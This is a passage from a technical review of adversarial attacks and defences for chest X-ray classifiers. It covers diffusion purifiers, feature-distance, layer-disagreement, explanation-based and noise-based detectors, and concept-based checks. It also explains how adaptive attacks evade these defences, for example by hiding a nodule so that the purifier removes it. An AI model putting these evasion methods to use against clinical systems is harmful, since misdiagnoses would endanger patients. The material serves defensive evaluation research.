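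Differences in scoring explain most of the gap between the figures of 17.19 and 42.75 per cent. Kassis and colleagues checked ten runs at every attack step and counted a single error as a success, so the attacker had many chances to succeed by luck. Their majority-vote figure is close to Du's. Their larger classifier doesn't account for the low figure, because it was slightly more robust in Lee and Kim's tests. DiffPure's robust accuracy against these attacks is therefore about 40 per cent once luck is averaged out, and much lower if the attacker is allowed to keep trying.

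DiffPure beat adversarial training in Nie's tests but not in Lee and Kim's later comparison, where an adversarially trained network of the same design kept 66.01 per cent accuracy under PGD, against 46.84 per cent for DiffPure. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of a larger adversarially trained network lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03 to 58.24 per cent.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the fall came later:

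| Evaluation | Scoring | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One run | 40.93 | 44.39 |
| Lee and Kim | One run | 38.71 | – |
| Du and colleagues | Combined prediction of 50 runs | 22 | 34 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of eight runs | – | 29.69 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of eight runs wrong | – | 12.11 |

Lee and Kim ran only 20 attack steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, which may be why they found so little change. Du and colleagues ran 50 steps with exact gradients and measured 22 per cent. They used only 100 images, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 31 per cent, but even 31 is well below Nie's figure.

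### Robustness with the noise fixed

Liu and Wei removed all randomness by using the same noise in the attack and the test. The accuracy of their version of the purifier fell from 71.9 to 23.7 per cent under PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 63.7 to 29.5 per cent under BPDA on ImageNet at 4/255. Attacks that averaged over noise draws, without fixing the noise, had left accuracy at about 59 per cent on both datasets.

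They regard only the lower figures as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to randomness obscuring the gradients. That seems slightly harsh, because if a hospital draws unpredictable noise for every radiograph, the attacker cannot know it in advance, so some of the extra protection is real. But that protection lasts only until someone finds a better way to search for changes that work under most draws, and nobody can say when that will happen.

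Their study also tested the usual explanation of purification, that it moves an attacked image back towards the clean original. It does the opposite. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the original rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. The protection comes from compression instead: with the noise fixed, the purifier sends similar images to almost the same output. The compression rate is

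c = ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

so a smaller c means that less of the change δ survives. More noise gave a smaller c and a higher robust accuracy:

| Noise steps | Compression rate | Robust accuracy, fixed noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3 |

The purifier thus shrinks an attack to a fifth or a quarter of its size, and the classifier has to withstand what remains. The purifier strongly shrinks changes that look unlike natural images but only weakly shrinks those that resemble natural variation.

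### Improved purifiers

Lee and Kim proposed a purifier that cleans each image eight times, gently at first. Its robust accuracy was 55.82 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 42.15 per cent on ImageNet, nine and three points higher than DiffPure on the same tests. However, they had to approximate the purifier's gradients. *Purify++* (2023) also beat DiffPure, but under Nie's attack settings, which later work showed to be too weak. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) followed Lee and Kim's stricter guidelines, and Nguyen and Ta (2026) did the same, with 20 draws per step.

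Other recent purifiers have faced weaker tests. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) chooses the amount of noise separately for each image and describes an adaptive attack that uses BPDA. *PurSAMERE* (2026) makes purification deterministic and gives the attacker the random seed, so randomness no longer hinders the attack, but the attack still relies on BPDA, with up to 200 steps. More steps may not make up for a poor gradient. On DiffPure, BPDA overstated robust accuracy by about 35 points compared with the surrogate.

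Purifiers that clean by optimisation have a less visible flaw. They improve the image z in small steps that lower some score U:

z_new = z − η∇U(z)

The derivative of this step is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of U. *TARO* (2026) warns that standard software treats ∇U as a constant by default. The computed derivative is then just I, so an attack that looks exact is actually BPDA.

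MimicDiffusion is a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the received image only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 92 per cent. When Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives, accuracy at 8/255 fell to between 25 and 28 per cent by majority vote, and below 5 per cent if any error counted.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) includes a simple check that other evaluations could copy, which is to keep running the attack after it seems to have finished. On 20 images of web-shop pages, the extra steps lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the attack on the second had clearly stopped too early.

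### From photographs to radiographs

A brief search of a preprint server and PubMed found no adaptive attack on a purified chest X-ray classifier, though one may exist. The closest experiment it found was Kansal and colleagues' test of a COVID-19 denoiser, in which the attack did not account for the denoiser. The computation required may be one reason for the gap, since *Keep It Real* needed two high-end processors for two days to attack a purifier with only nine steps. But that doesn't explain the lack of tests on single-pass denoisers, which take little computation to attack. Lee and Kim attacked DISCO, a single-pass purifier for photographs, and found that its robust accuracy was 47.18 per cent under BPDA but zero with direct gradients.

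The percentages for photographs don't carry over to radiographs, partly because the number of classes differs. Guessing is right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, so 42 per cent accuracy is useful there. On a balanced two-class task such as pneumonia against normal, 42 per cent would be worse than guessing. Having only one wrong answer should make the attacker's task harder, but every error is then in the same direction, so the gradients from different runs may cancel out less.

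Larger images probably favour the attacker. At the same budget per pixel and the same noise level, a coordinated pattern over the 50,176 pixels of a radiograph stands out from the noise four times as far as one over CIFAR-10's 3,072 values. A hospital could purify the full-size image before shrinking it for the classifier. An image of 2,000 by 3,000 pixels has about 92 times as many pixels as a 256 by 256 one, so an attacker might need over 400 GB of memory to calculate an exact gradient through even a single denoising step. That wouldn't protect the hospital for long, because the purifier would face similar memory limits and probably process the image in tiles. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* has already calculated exact gradients through tiled purifiers.

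Chest X-ray classifiers may also be too fragile for compression to protect them. At a compression rate of 0.23, an attack of 8/255 would shrink to about 1.8/255, still six times the budget PGD used to defeat Ma's pneumothorax classifier. This inference is rough because Liu and Wei measured compression with random changes to small photographs, and the part of an attack that survives compression may not point in the most harmful direction.

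An attacker could also make a subtle lesion faint enough for the purifier to remove. Kassis and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks work mainly by controlling what the purifier produces, rather than by getting a perturbation through it intact. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker could darken the nodule in the previous section's example from 20 grey levels above its surroundings to 12. A doctor might still see it, but the noisy image would be only about seven times as probable with the nodule as without it, instead of 270 times. An ideal denoiser would nearly always leave the nodule out, and the classifier would correctly report that the purified image shows none. The search found no experiment that has tried this on radiographs.

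The purifier's training images also matter. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on different collections. With a model trained on CIFAR-10 itself, accuracy was 90.79 per cent on clean images and 35.48 per cent under attack. With one trained on pictures of food, it was 82.75 per cent on clean images and only 7.65 per cent under attack. A hospital that checked only clean accuracy would see a moderate loss and miss the much larger loss of robustness. The effect should be smaller for a purifier trained on radiographs from another country or age group, because these are much closer to the hospital's own than food is to the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. The number of training images may also matter, but nobody has measured how it affects robustness, and Imam's purifier was trained on only about 5,000 radiographs.

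### Attacks that look like ordinary radiographs

A purifier removes image features that are unlikely given its training images. The diffusion attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* is designed to produce images that look like typical radiographs, so a purifier may leave its adversarial changes in place. This is an inference, since the study did not test diffusion purification.

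Results on other images also suggest that purification can miss natural-looking attacks. The most direct evidence is Liu and Wei's finding that purification preserves natural-looking variation. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, describe existing purifiers as poor at stopping unrestricted adversarial examples. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists a diffusion-based attack that kept working after DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them by visual similarity instead of a pixel budget. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet to zero, even with majority voting. On a radiograph, smooth changes in brightness could pass for differences in exposure or soft tissue.

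Work by Dai and colleagues also gives a reason to expect purification to help. They argue that adversarial images of both kinds lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, where small disturbances can undo them. In one test, converting attacked photographs to whole-number pixel values restored accuracy to 38 per cent. The chest X-ray attack keeps the successful image closest to the original. That image may well lie near the boundary, so redrawing it with fresh noise could restore the right diagnosis by chance. An attacker who included the purifier in the search could look for images further from the boundary.

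## Detection experiments: image statistics, added noise and explanations

A purifier alters every radiograph it receives. A detector alters none, but it can stop the classifier's answer from reaching anyone. It calculates a suspicion score s(x) for each image and compares it with a threshold τ:

- if s(x) ≤ τ, the hospital sees the diagnosis f(x)
- if s(x) > τ, the software withholds the diagnosis and asks for a human reading

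With a detector in place, an attacker who wants a wrong diagnosis has to make the classifier mislabel the image (f(x′) ≠ y) while keeping the detector's score at or below its threshold (s(x′) ≤ τ). Flagging an attack does not recover the right diagnosis, so the benefit depends on someone being available to read the image. A detector also does not protect against an attacker who only wants to slow a department down, since that attacker can set off alarms on purpose.

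The hybrid detector by Chahid and colleagues calculates its score partly from image statistics, such as the skewness of brightness values, while most other medical detectors measure how the classifier responds to the image.

### Distance from normal features

Li and Zhu (2020), in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, modelled what ordinary radiographs look like inside a DenseNet-121. Near its output, the network summarises each image x as a list of 1,024 features, h(x). The detector works as follows:

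1. Record h(x) for every clean training image in ChestX-ray14.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to these lists by calculating their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, with a small constant added to the diagonal of Σ.
3. For each new image, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean.
4. Withhold the diagnosis if the distance is larger than it was for 95 per cent of the training images.

The squared distance is

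D² = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, D also depends on which features normally rise together. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but D is 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second, because the features rarely move in opposite directions.

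Small shifts in many features also add up to a large change in D². If the features are Gaussian, D² averages 1,024 for clean images, with a standard deviation of about 45. An attack that shifts each of 1,024 uncorrelated features by half a standard deviation raises average D² by 256, more than five times the standard deviation of D² for clean images.

Li and Zhu attacked 1,000 test images with FGSM, BIM, PGD and PGD with momentum. When the attacks used the classifier's own gradients and a budget of 0.02, the detector's F1 score was 0.936 for FGSM and 0.975 for the others. If the false-alarm rate was 5 per cent on the test images too, the detector caught practically every attacked image at 0.975. For attacks transferred from a ResNet-50, with a budget of 0.05, the lowest F1 score was 0.903, which means that the detector caught about 86 per cent on the same assumption. The tests with the classifier's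 own gradients are grey-box because the attacker ignored the detector, although Li and Zhu call them white-box.

These results fit the finding by Ma and colleagues that attacked medical images are easy to detect from their features. Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, offer a reason. Take a network with two classes whose last layer multiplies feature zᵢ by a weight wᵢ₀ for class 0 and wᵢ₁ for class 1. An attacker aiming for class 1 tries to lower the loss J = −log p₁, whose slope along each feature is

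∂J/∂zᵢ = (1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

The factor 1 − p₁ is always positive and the weights are fixed, so the slope for a given feature never changes sign. Every step of the attack therefore moves that feature in the same direction, and the steps add up until the features reach a region where those of clean images rarely lie. With more than two classes, this is guaranteed only for features whose weight is largest for the attacker's chosen class.

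The proof is about the pull on the features, but a real attacker can change only pixels. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured the features, and found that successive steps and different attacks moved them in similar directions. When they tried to move the features as far as possible with small pixel changes, the features of chest X-rays and retinal images moved further than those of photographs.

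How far the features move depends on when the attacker stops. An attack that runs for a fixed 20 steps usually continues well after the diagnosis has changed, which makes it easier to detect than necessary.

### The 2026 tuberculosis study

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Chest X-Ray Classification*, Lee, Wong and Ebadi (2026) added the Gaussian detector to six classifiers that label radiographs as healthy, tuberculosis or COVID-19. Three are convolutional networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNet) and three are transformers (ViT Base, DeiT and DISTL, which learns partly from unlabelled images). They used a collection of about 76,000 radiographs, most of them showing COVID-19, and a more balanced one of 10,288. They cropped every image to the lungs before classification.

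The attacks were FGSM, PGD, BIM and PGD with momentum. The budget was 0.02, and the iterative attacks used 20 steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range where the four attacks gave different results.

| Classifier | Larger set: clean | Attacked | Attacked, with detector | Balanced set: clean | Attacked | Attacked, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 96.7 | 47.2–53.9 | 96.9 | 94.9 | 0.5–53.5 | 96.9 |
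| DenseNet121 | 97.6 | 39.6–49.7 | 98.1–98.5 | 93.8 | 4.5–10.6 | 96.6 |
| MobileNet | 98.5 | 36.0–38.3 | 76.0–99.4 | 94.3 | 45.1–46.6 | 96.2 |
| ViT Base | 96.2 | 3.7–25.3 | 81.1–96.4 | 94.2 | 29.9–34.7 | 95.4 |
| DeiT | 98.2 | 19.1–23.0 | 86.4–90.1 | 95.2 | 46.2–47.1 | 94.6 |
| DISTL | 98.8 | 29.8–38.0 | 97.5–98.3 | 93.6 | 5.1–21.7 | 95.8 |

With the detector, five of the six classifiers appear more accurate under attack than on clean images in the balanced set. Their scores are identical to three decimal places for all four attacks. Lee and colleagues explain that they scored only the images that passed the detector. If the detector rejected every attacked image, the scores come only from the clean images it accepted, which are the same for every attack.

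They do not report how many images the detector refused, so we can't tell from the accuracy whether the system is usable. Suppose two detectors both refuse all the attacked images, but one refuses 5 per cent of the clean images and the other refuses 60 per cent. Both could score 97 per cent. The second might even score higher, because it would probably keep the most typical radiographs. Li and Zhu saw a small effect of this kind. Their classifier's AUROC was 0.820 on the images that passed the detector, compared with 0.817 on clean images with no detector, and they suggest that the detector had refused some difficult clean images.

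The lower scores are more informative because they show that the detector accepted some attacked images. MobileNet was 98.5 per cent accurate on clean images from the larger set and 36.0 per cent accurate under BIM. Adding the detector raised its accuracy under BIM to 76.0 per cent. If MobileNet kept the first two accuracies on the clean and attacked images that the detector accepted, about a third of the accepted images were attacked.

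Lee and colleagues conclude that the detector is far better than adversarial training, which left ResNet50 with an accuracy of about 39 to 42 per cent on the larger set. But the retrained networks had to diagnose every image. They also did worse than the undefended ResNet50, which suggests that the retraining went wrong.

In a second test, Lee and colleagues built the attacks on a separate DenseNet121 with a budget of 0.05. For each of the four attack methods, the undefended MobileNet and DeiT had exactly the same accuracy on the balanced set as under the white-box attacks. An error seems likely, because different gradients and a larger budget should have changed at least some of these eight figures. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector, which they list as a limitation.

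### Disagreement between layers

A vision transformer processes an image through a series of blocks. Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022), in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, noticed that attacks disturb the later blocks much more than the early ones. They trained an extra classifier on the output of each of the first five blocks, which gives six predictions for each radiograph when combined with the original classifier.

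For diagnosis, SEViT takes a majority vote. For detection, it measures disagreement. If qᵢ is the list of probabilities from classifier i, the score is

s(x) = √( Σ D(qᵢ ‖ qⱼ)² ), summed over all pairs i and j

where D is the KL divergence. Suppose an early classifier gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.9. If the final classifier gives 0.8, the divergence is 0.04. If an attack has pushed the final classifier down to 0.05, it is 2.4.

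On tuberculosis radiographs and retinal photographs, the detector separated clean images from successful PGD, BIM, AutoPGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks with an average AUROC of 0.93. It did worse when the perturbation budget was small and the test included failed attacks. Almalik and colleagues point out that many of the images it missed had not fooled the transformer, so missing them does little harm.

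The attacker in these tests knew the transformer but not the extra classifiers. An attacker who knew about both could try to push all six classifiers towards the same wrong answer, which would fool the vote and leave little disagreement to detect. Almalik and colleagues suggest choosing some of the classifiers at random for each image to make this harder, but they left testing this to future work. The extra classifiers are also large, and at the size Imam and colleagues report, five of them together have more than three billion parameters.

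### Unusual explanations

Attribution methods explain a diagnosis by scoring how much each pixel contributed to it. One such method, SHAP, estimates how much the classifier's expected output changes when a pixel's value becomes known, averaged over different sets of already known pixels. In 2019, *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* used SHAP to detect attacks on photographs, scoring the network's internal features instead of pixels. Watson and Al Moubayed (2021) applied the idea to chest X-rays in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*.

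A linear classifier shows why an attack might leave a trace. If the pixels are independent, the SHAP value of pixel i is

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − average value of pixel i)

An FGSM attack that hides a disease changes each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, so every φᵢ falls by ε|wᵢ|. In the earlier example, the average fall is only 0.00003, but all 50,176 values fall together, which rarely happens by chance.

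Watson and Al Moubayed trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR images with 82 per cent accuracy. They ran PGD on each image until the diagnosis was wrong, then calculated SHAP values for the clean and attacked images. A convolutional network trained to tell the two sets of values apart was 100 per cent accurate for both PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks.

That network learned from labelled examples of attacks, which a hospital may not have for a new attack method. Watson and Al Moubayed therefore also trained autoencoders to reproduce the SHAP values of clean images, assuming these would reproduce unfamiliar patterns badly. The paper's headline accuracy of 88 per cent is presumably for the autoencoders. They worked equally well when the attack changed from PGD to Carlini-Wagner or the reverse. They still required some attack examples, because a second classifier had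 to learn which reconstruction errors indicated an attack.

### A jump after added noise

The noise test needs no extra network. It adds weak random noise to the image, runs the classifier again and checks whether the prediction has changed. *The Odds are Odd* proposed a test of this kind for photographs in 2019, on the grounds that noise partly undoes an attack but barely affects a clean image.

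Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tried a similar test on three types of medical image, including the paediatric pneumonia set. They added noise eight times, took the median change in the predicted probability, and flagged the image if this exceeded

θ = 2 × the standard deviation of the change on clean images

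For a ResNet50V2 on the chest X-rays, the test detected 99.1 per cent of attacked images with a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent, averaged over FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool. The detection and false-alarm rates were 96.3 and 3.7 per cent for InceptionV3, and 92.2 and 4.0 per cent for a vision transformer.

The 99.1 per cent detection rate covers only successful attacks on images that the classifier had classified correctly before the attack. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska included failed attacks, the rate fell to 93.8 per cent for the initially correct images and 86.1 per cent for all 624 test images. The 86.1 per cent figure includes 67 radiographs that were misclassified even before the attack, of which the test flagged only about 15. Leaving out failed attacks is defensible, because missing an attack does no harm if the diagnosis doesn't change.

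The choice of noise strength is harder to defend. On the X-ray classifiers, the best strength was 0.01 for DeepFool and 0.05 for the other attacks. The strength was apparently matched to the attack in each test, because the false-alarm rate on clean X-rays with ResNet50V2 was 1.0 per cent in the DeepFool test and about 3 per cent in the others. A hospital would have to pick one strength without knowing which attack to expect.

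The attacks also stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which made them unusually easy for noise to undo.

### Why barely successful attacks are easy to undo

Let s now be the classifier's raw score for the correct diagnosis, so that a negative value means an error. If η is random noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel, the average score after adding it is approximately

s(x′) + (σ²/2) × the sum of the second derivatives of s at x′

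In a linear classifier the second derivatives are zero, so on average noise does not undo an attack. A deep network is curved, and the attacker has moved the image towards a low point of the score s. Around a low point the score rises in most directions, so random noise tends to raise it.

Whether that corrects the diagnosis depends on how far the attack has gone. For simplicity, noise is assumed to raise the score by 2 in every case in the table.

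| Attack | Score before noise | Score after noise | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the first error | −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Continued for a while | −3 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Continued much further | −6 | −4 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

Noise restores the right diagnosis only in the first case. The probability also changes most in that case, because the curve that turns scores into probabilities is steepest near a probability of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, the detector would miss the third attack.

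Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that a simple blur corrected 80 per cent of attacked images that the network had only just misclassified. An attack needed about three times as much distortion to survive the blur. But when they included the blur in the attack's calculations, it needed no extra distortion.

Continuing an attack past the first error makes it harder to detect with the noise test but easier to detect from its features, which move further from normal. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska found the Mahalanobis detector less accurate than their own, perhaps partly because attacks that stop early leave the features closer to normal. Using both types of detector together might make detection harder to evade, but none of these studies tried it.

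### What a false-alarm rate means in a hospital

Nobody knows how often people attack chest X-ray classifiers, but it is presumably rare. If π is the share of images that someone has attacked, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged image is really an attack is

πd / ( πd + (1 − π)a )

If one image in 10,000 is attacked, a detector with the ResNet50V2 detection rate of 99.1 per cent and false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent will probably catch the attack, but it will also flag about 250 of the 9,999 clean images. Only 0.4 per cent of its alarms will be real. A department that takes 300 chest X-rays a day would have seven or eight false alarms a day and one attack about every 33 days, so staff would soon learn to expect every alarm to be false.

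Detecting more attacks hardly helps, since a detector that caught every attack would still raise 250 false alarms for each one. Reducing this to one false alarm per attack would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent. Showing that a detector had reached that rate would take around 30,000 clean images with no false alarms, and the paediatric test set has 624 images. Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which would still mean 100 false alarms per attack.

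A false alarm may do almost no harm if a radiologist reads every image anyway. Lee and colleagues, however, want tuberculosis screening for remote regions with few medical staff, where a patient may get no diagnosis if the system withholds one. False alarms may also mostly affect unusual patients. A detector that learned what is normal from adults could flag a child's radiograph, or one that shows a rare disease.

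### Detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors on small images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and got past all of them. Their underlying objection is that a detector may recognise traits of a particular attack rather than a property that every adversarial example must have. The objection applies equally to detectors that compare a diagnosis with named clinical findings.

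Their basic method treats "adversarial" as one more class. If Z_F lists the classifier's scores and Z_D is the detector's score, positive for a suspicious image, the new class gets

(Z_D(x) + 1) × the largest value in Z_F(x)

If the largest value is positive, this class scores highest whenever the detector flags the image. The attacker then runs an ordinary targeted attack towards a wrong class. If that class scores highest, the classifier has mislabelled the image and the detector has not flagged it.

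One detector, a separate network, caught 98 per cent of attacks on images of digits when the attacker ignored it. An attacker who knew about the detector always succeeded, with only about 10 per cent more distortion. Another detector, kernel density estimation, measures how common an image's features are, as the Gaussian detector does. It failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attacker who knew nothing about it, because in 80 per cent of cases the attacked image scored as more normal than the original.

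A third detector relied on border pixels, which are nearly always black in the original digits but were changed by the attack. An attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. Radiographs often have black margins too, so a detector trained on them could develop the same weakness.

The general result also holds for chest X-rays. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) modified the BIM and PGD attacks to take detection into account, which reduced a Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on paediatric radiographs from 1.00 to 0.

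*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced a Mahalanobis detector in 2018, argues that it is a strong assumption that an attacker knows the detector's means and covariance, because calculating them takes training data. But many chest X-ray datasets are public, and Carlini and Wagner evaded the kernel density detector on digits using only 5 per cent of the training images, none of which the defender had used. The 2018 paper also tested an attack that used knowledge of the detector, and the detector performed well. However, that attack created meaningless images with normal-looking features, so it did not test whether someone could alter a real image and escape detection.

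Other researchers accept the objection and try to make the features harder to manipulate. *Medical Aegis* (2021) combines a component that limits the attacker's control over the features with a detector for traces of the attack, especially in the network's early layers. *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (2020) pairs detection with adversarial training. Both approaches are sensible because a detector that relies on a classifier's features can be no more reliable than those features.

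Carlini and Wagner consider randomness the most promising defence. The detector they found hardest to defeat switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer changed. Their first attack designed with knowledge of the detector failed, as the detector still caught 60 per cent of the images. They then attacked many random versions of the network at once and succeeded 98 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took five times the usual distortion, though the changes were still invisible.

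Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska make a similar case for their noise test. They argue that an attack that survives noise is difficult to create, and conclude that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method, but they did not try one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) had already criticised the test in *The Odds are Odd* for assuming that every adversarial example shares the quirks of standard attacks, and *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) set out to bypass that test. The obvious experiment would continue the attack past the first error and average its gradient over many draws of noise. With 20 draws per step, this would take about 20 times as much computation as ordinary PGD with the same number of steps. It would still take far less than attacking a diffusion purifier, because each draw needs only one forward and one backward pass through the classifier.

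## Concept-based detection: checking the diagnosis against clinical findings

Concept-based detection compares the classifier's diagnosis with clinical concepts, which are findings a radiologist can name. If the classifier labels a radiograph healthy but a second model detects fluid at the base of a lung, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can check that spot. A detector based on feature distances can show that a radiograph is unusual, but not what a radiologist should look at.

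Papers on the subject tend to merge three claims. A concept-based model may be harder to attack, its concepts may reveal an attack on another classifier, and they may help a clinician understand an error. Evidence for one claim gives little support to the others.

### Where the concepts come from

Labelling findings by hand on every image is slow, so most chest X-ray studies extract the labels from reports. In *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024), a consultant radiologist read 100 reports and highlighted phrases that would matter when diagnosing by eye. These phrases yielded 28 concepts, 24 for cancer and four for a healthy scan. Software then searched each report for the phrases, skipped negated mentions, and recorded each concept as present or absent. The radiologist chose the concepts for CoRPA, the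 same team's later attack, in under an hour.

However, a report doesn't list everything visible. A radiologist who has written "pleural effusion" has little reason to add that the costophrenic angle is blunted, so the software may record a visible finding as absent. Many of the phrases also name a disease. In the CoRPA list, Rafferty and colleagues count "pleural effusion" as the concept effusion, "pneumonia" as pneumonitis, "lung cancer" as mass and "pneumothorax" as absent lung markings. A network trained on such labels is therefore partly a second diagnostic classifier, even though its outputs are labelled as concepts.

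Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler (2024), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts*, need no labelled images for their concepts. They use a vision-language model, which represents radiographs and phrases as points in the same space. If T(concept) is the point for "An image of chest xray with" the concept, and T(none) the point for the same phrase with "No Finding", the concept's direction is

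c = ( T(concept) − T(none) ) / ‖T(concept) − T(none)‖

They built 192 directions this way, 174 of them from findings in PadChest and the rest from suggestions by ChatGPT. Adding another takes only a new phrase, but the direction may not match what radiologists look for. Sadashivaiah and colleagues calculated which concepts would change a DenseNet-121's prediction from "No Finding" to a disease, and compared the top five with lists from radiologists. The top five included the main sign of an enlarged heart 97 per cent of the time, but on average only 46 per cent of the two main signs of pleural effusion.

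### Directions inside the classifier

A concept activation vector is a direction in the classifier's own internal representation. Let h(x) be the list of values at one layer for a radiograph x. To find the vector for a blunted costophrenic angle, a researcher would:

1. Collect radiographs that show the finding and a random set for comparison.
2. Calculate h(x) for each of them.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups.
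4. Take the unit vector v at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the images with the finding.

The product v · h(x) measures how strongly the concept appears in an image. Concept sensitivity measures how much a diagnosis depends on it. If g_k is the part of the network that turns h(x) into the raw score for disease k, the sensitivity is

S_k(x) = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v

The sensitivity is the rate at which the disease score rises as the representation moves along v. For example, if the representation has two values, the gradient is (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because this is positive, adding a little of the concept raises the disease score.

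A detector that relies on sensitivity has to use a layer before the final feature layer. A DenseNet-121 calculates each raw score as a weighted sum of its last 1,024 features, so the gradient at that layer is just the list of weights, and S_k is the same for every image, attacked or not.

### Concept bottleneck models

The 2024 lung cancer model, later named ClinicXAI, is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts from the image and then derives the diagnosis from those concepts alone. Its developers trained and tested it on 2,374 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, half labelled with a lung lesion and half with no finding. With all 28 concepts, the top-scoring concept captured only 27.3 per cent of the concepts in the reports. This rose to 97.1 per cent after the radiologist merged the concepts into six groups. A decision tree that used the six groups had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with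 0.78 for an InceptionV3 network that classified the images directly.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, derive the diagnosis differently. Their model, XpertCausal, starts from the probability that a patient's diseases would produce each finding:

P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − λ_k) × (1 − η_1k) × (1 − η_2k) × …, with one η for each disease present

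Here λ_k is the chance of seeing the finding when none of the listed diseases is present, and η_jk is the strength of the link from disease j. A radiologist decided which links may exist among 11 concepts and six labels. The software learns the strengths of these links, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the findings.

XpertCausal had an average AUROC of 0.797 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.683 for InceptionV3. The baseline was weak, so this difference doesn't show that concepts generally improve accuracy. The DenseNet161 in the CoRPA experiments did better without concepts, on a similar selection of the same images.

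### The disagreement rule

Let p_f(d) be the classifier's probability for disease d, and p_c(d) the probability derived from the concepts. The suspicion score is the largest gap between them:

s(x) = max |p_f(d) − p_c(d)|, over all diseases d

If s(x) exceeds a threshold τ, the software withholds the diagnosis and shows a radiologist the findings that conflict with it. A short search found no published detector that applies this rule to chest X-rays, though one may exist. The newest chest X-ray concept models it found were XpertCausal and the system in *Beyond Explanation* (Thapa, Quest and colleagues, 2026). Neither paper tests its model against an attack.

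The following example uses invented numbers. One patient in five has a pleural effusion. The concept model scores two findings, effusion (visible fluid) and a blunted costophrenic angle. They appear with probabilities 0.81 and 0.64 in patients with the disease, and 0.05 and 0.10 in the others. An attacker makes the classifier call a diseased radiograph healthy, with p_f = 0.06, while the two concepts still score 0.91 and 0.84. Weighting "present" and "absent" by these scores gives:

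- with the disease: (0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.19) × (0.84 × 0.64 + 0.16 × 0.36) ≈ 0.449
- without it: (0.91 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.95) × (0.84 × 0.10 + 0.16 × 0.90) ≈ 0.030

Bayes' rule then gives p_c = (0.2 × 0.449) / (0.2 × 0.449 + 0.8 × 0.030) ≈ 0.79. The gap is 0.73, which exceeds τ = 0.5, so the software flags the image. The table shows four other cases.

| Radiograph | Classifier, p_f | Effusion score | Blunted angle score | From concepts, p_c | Gap | Flagged |
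|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, unaltered | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.05 | No |
| Effusion, attack on the classifier | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.73 | Yes |
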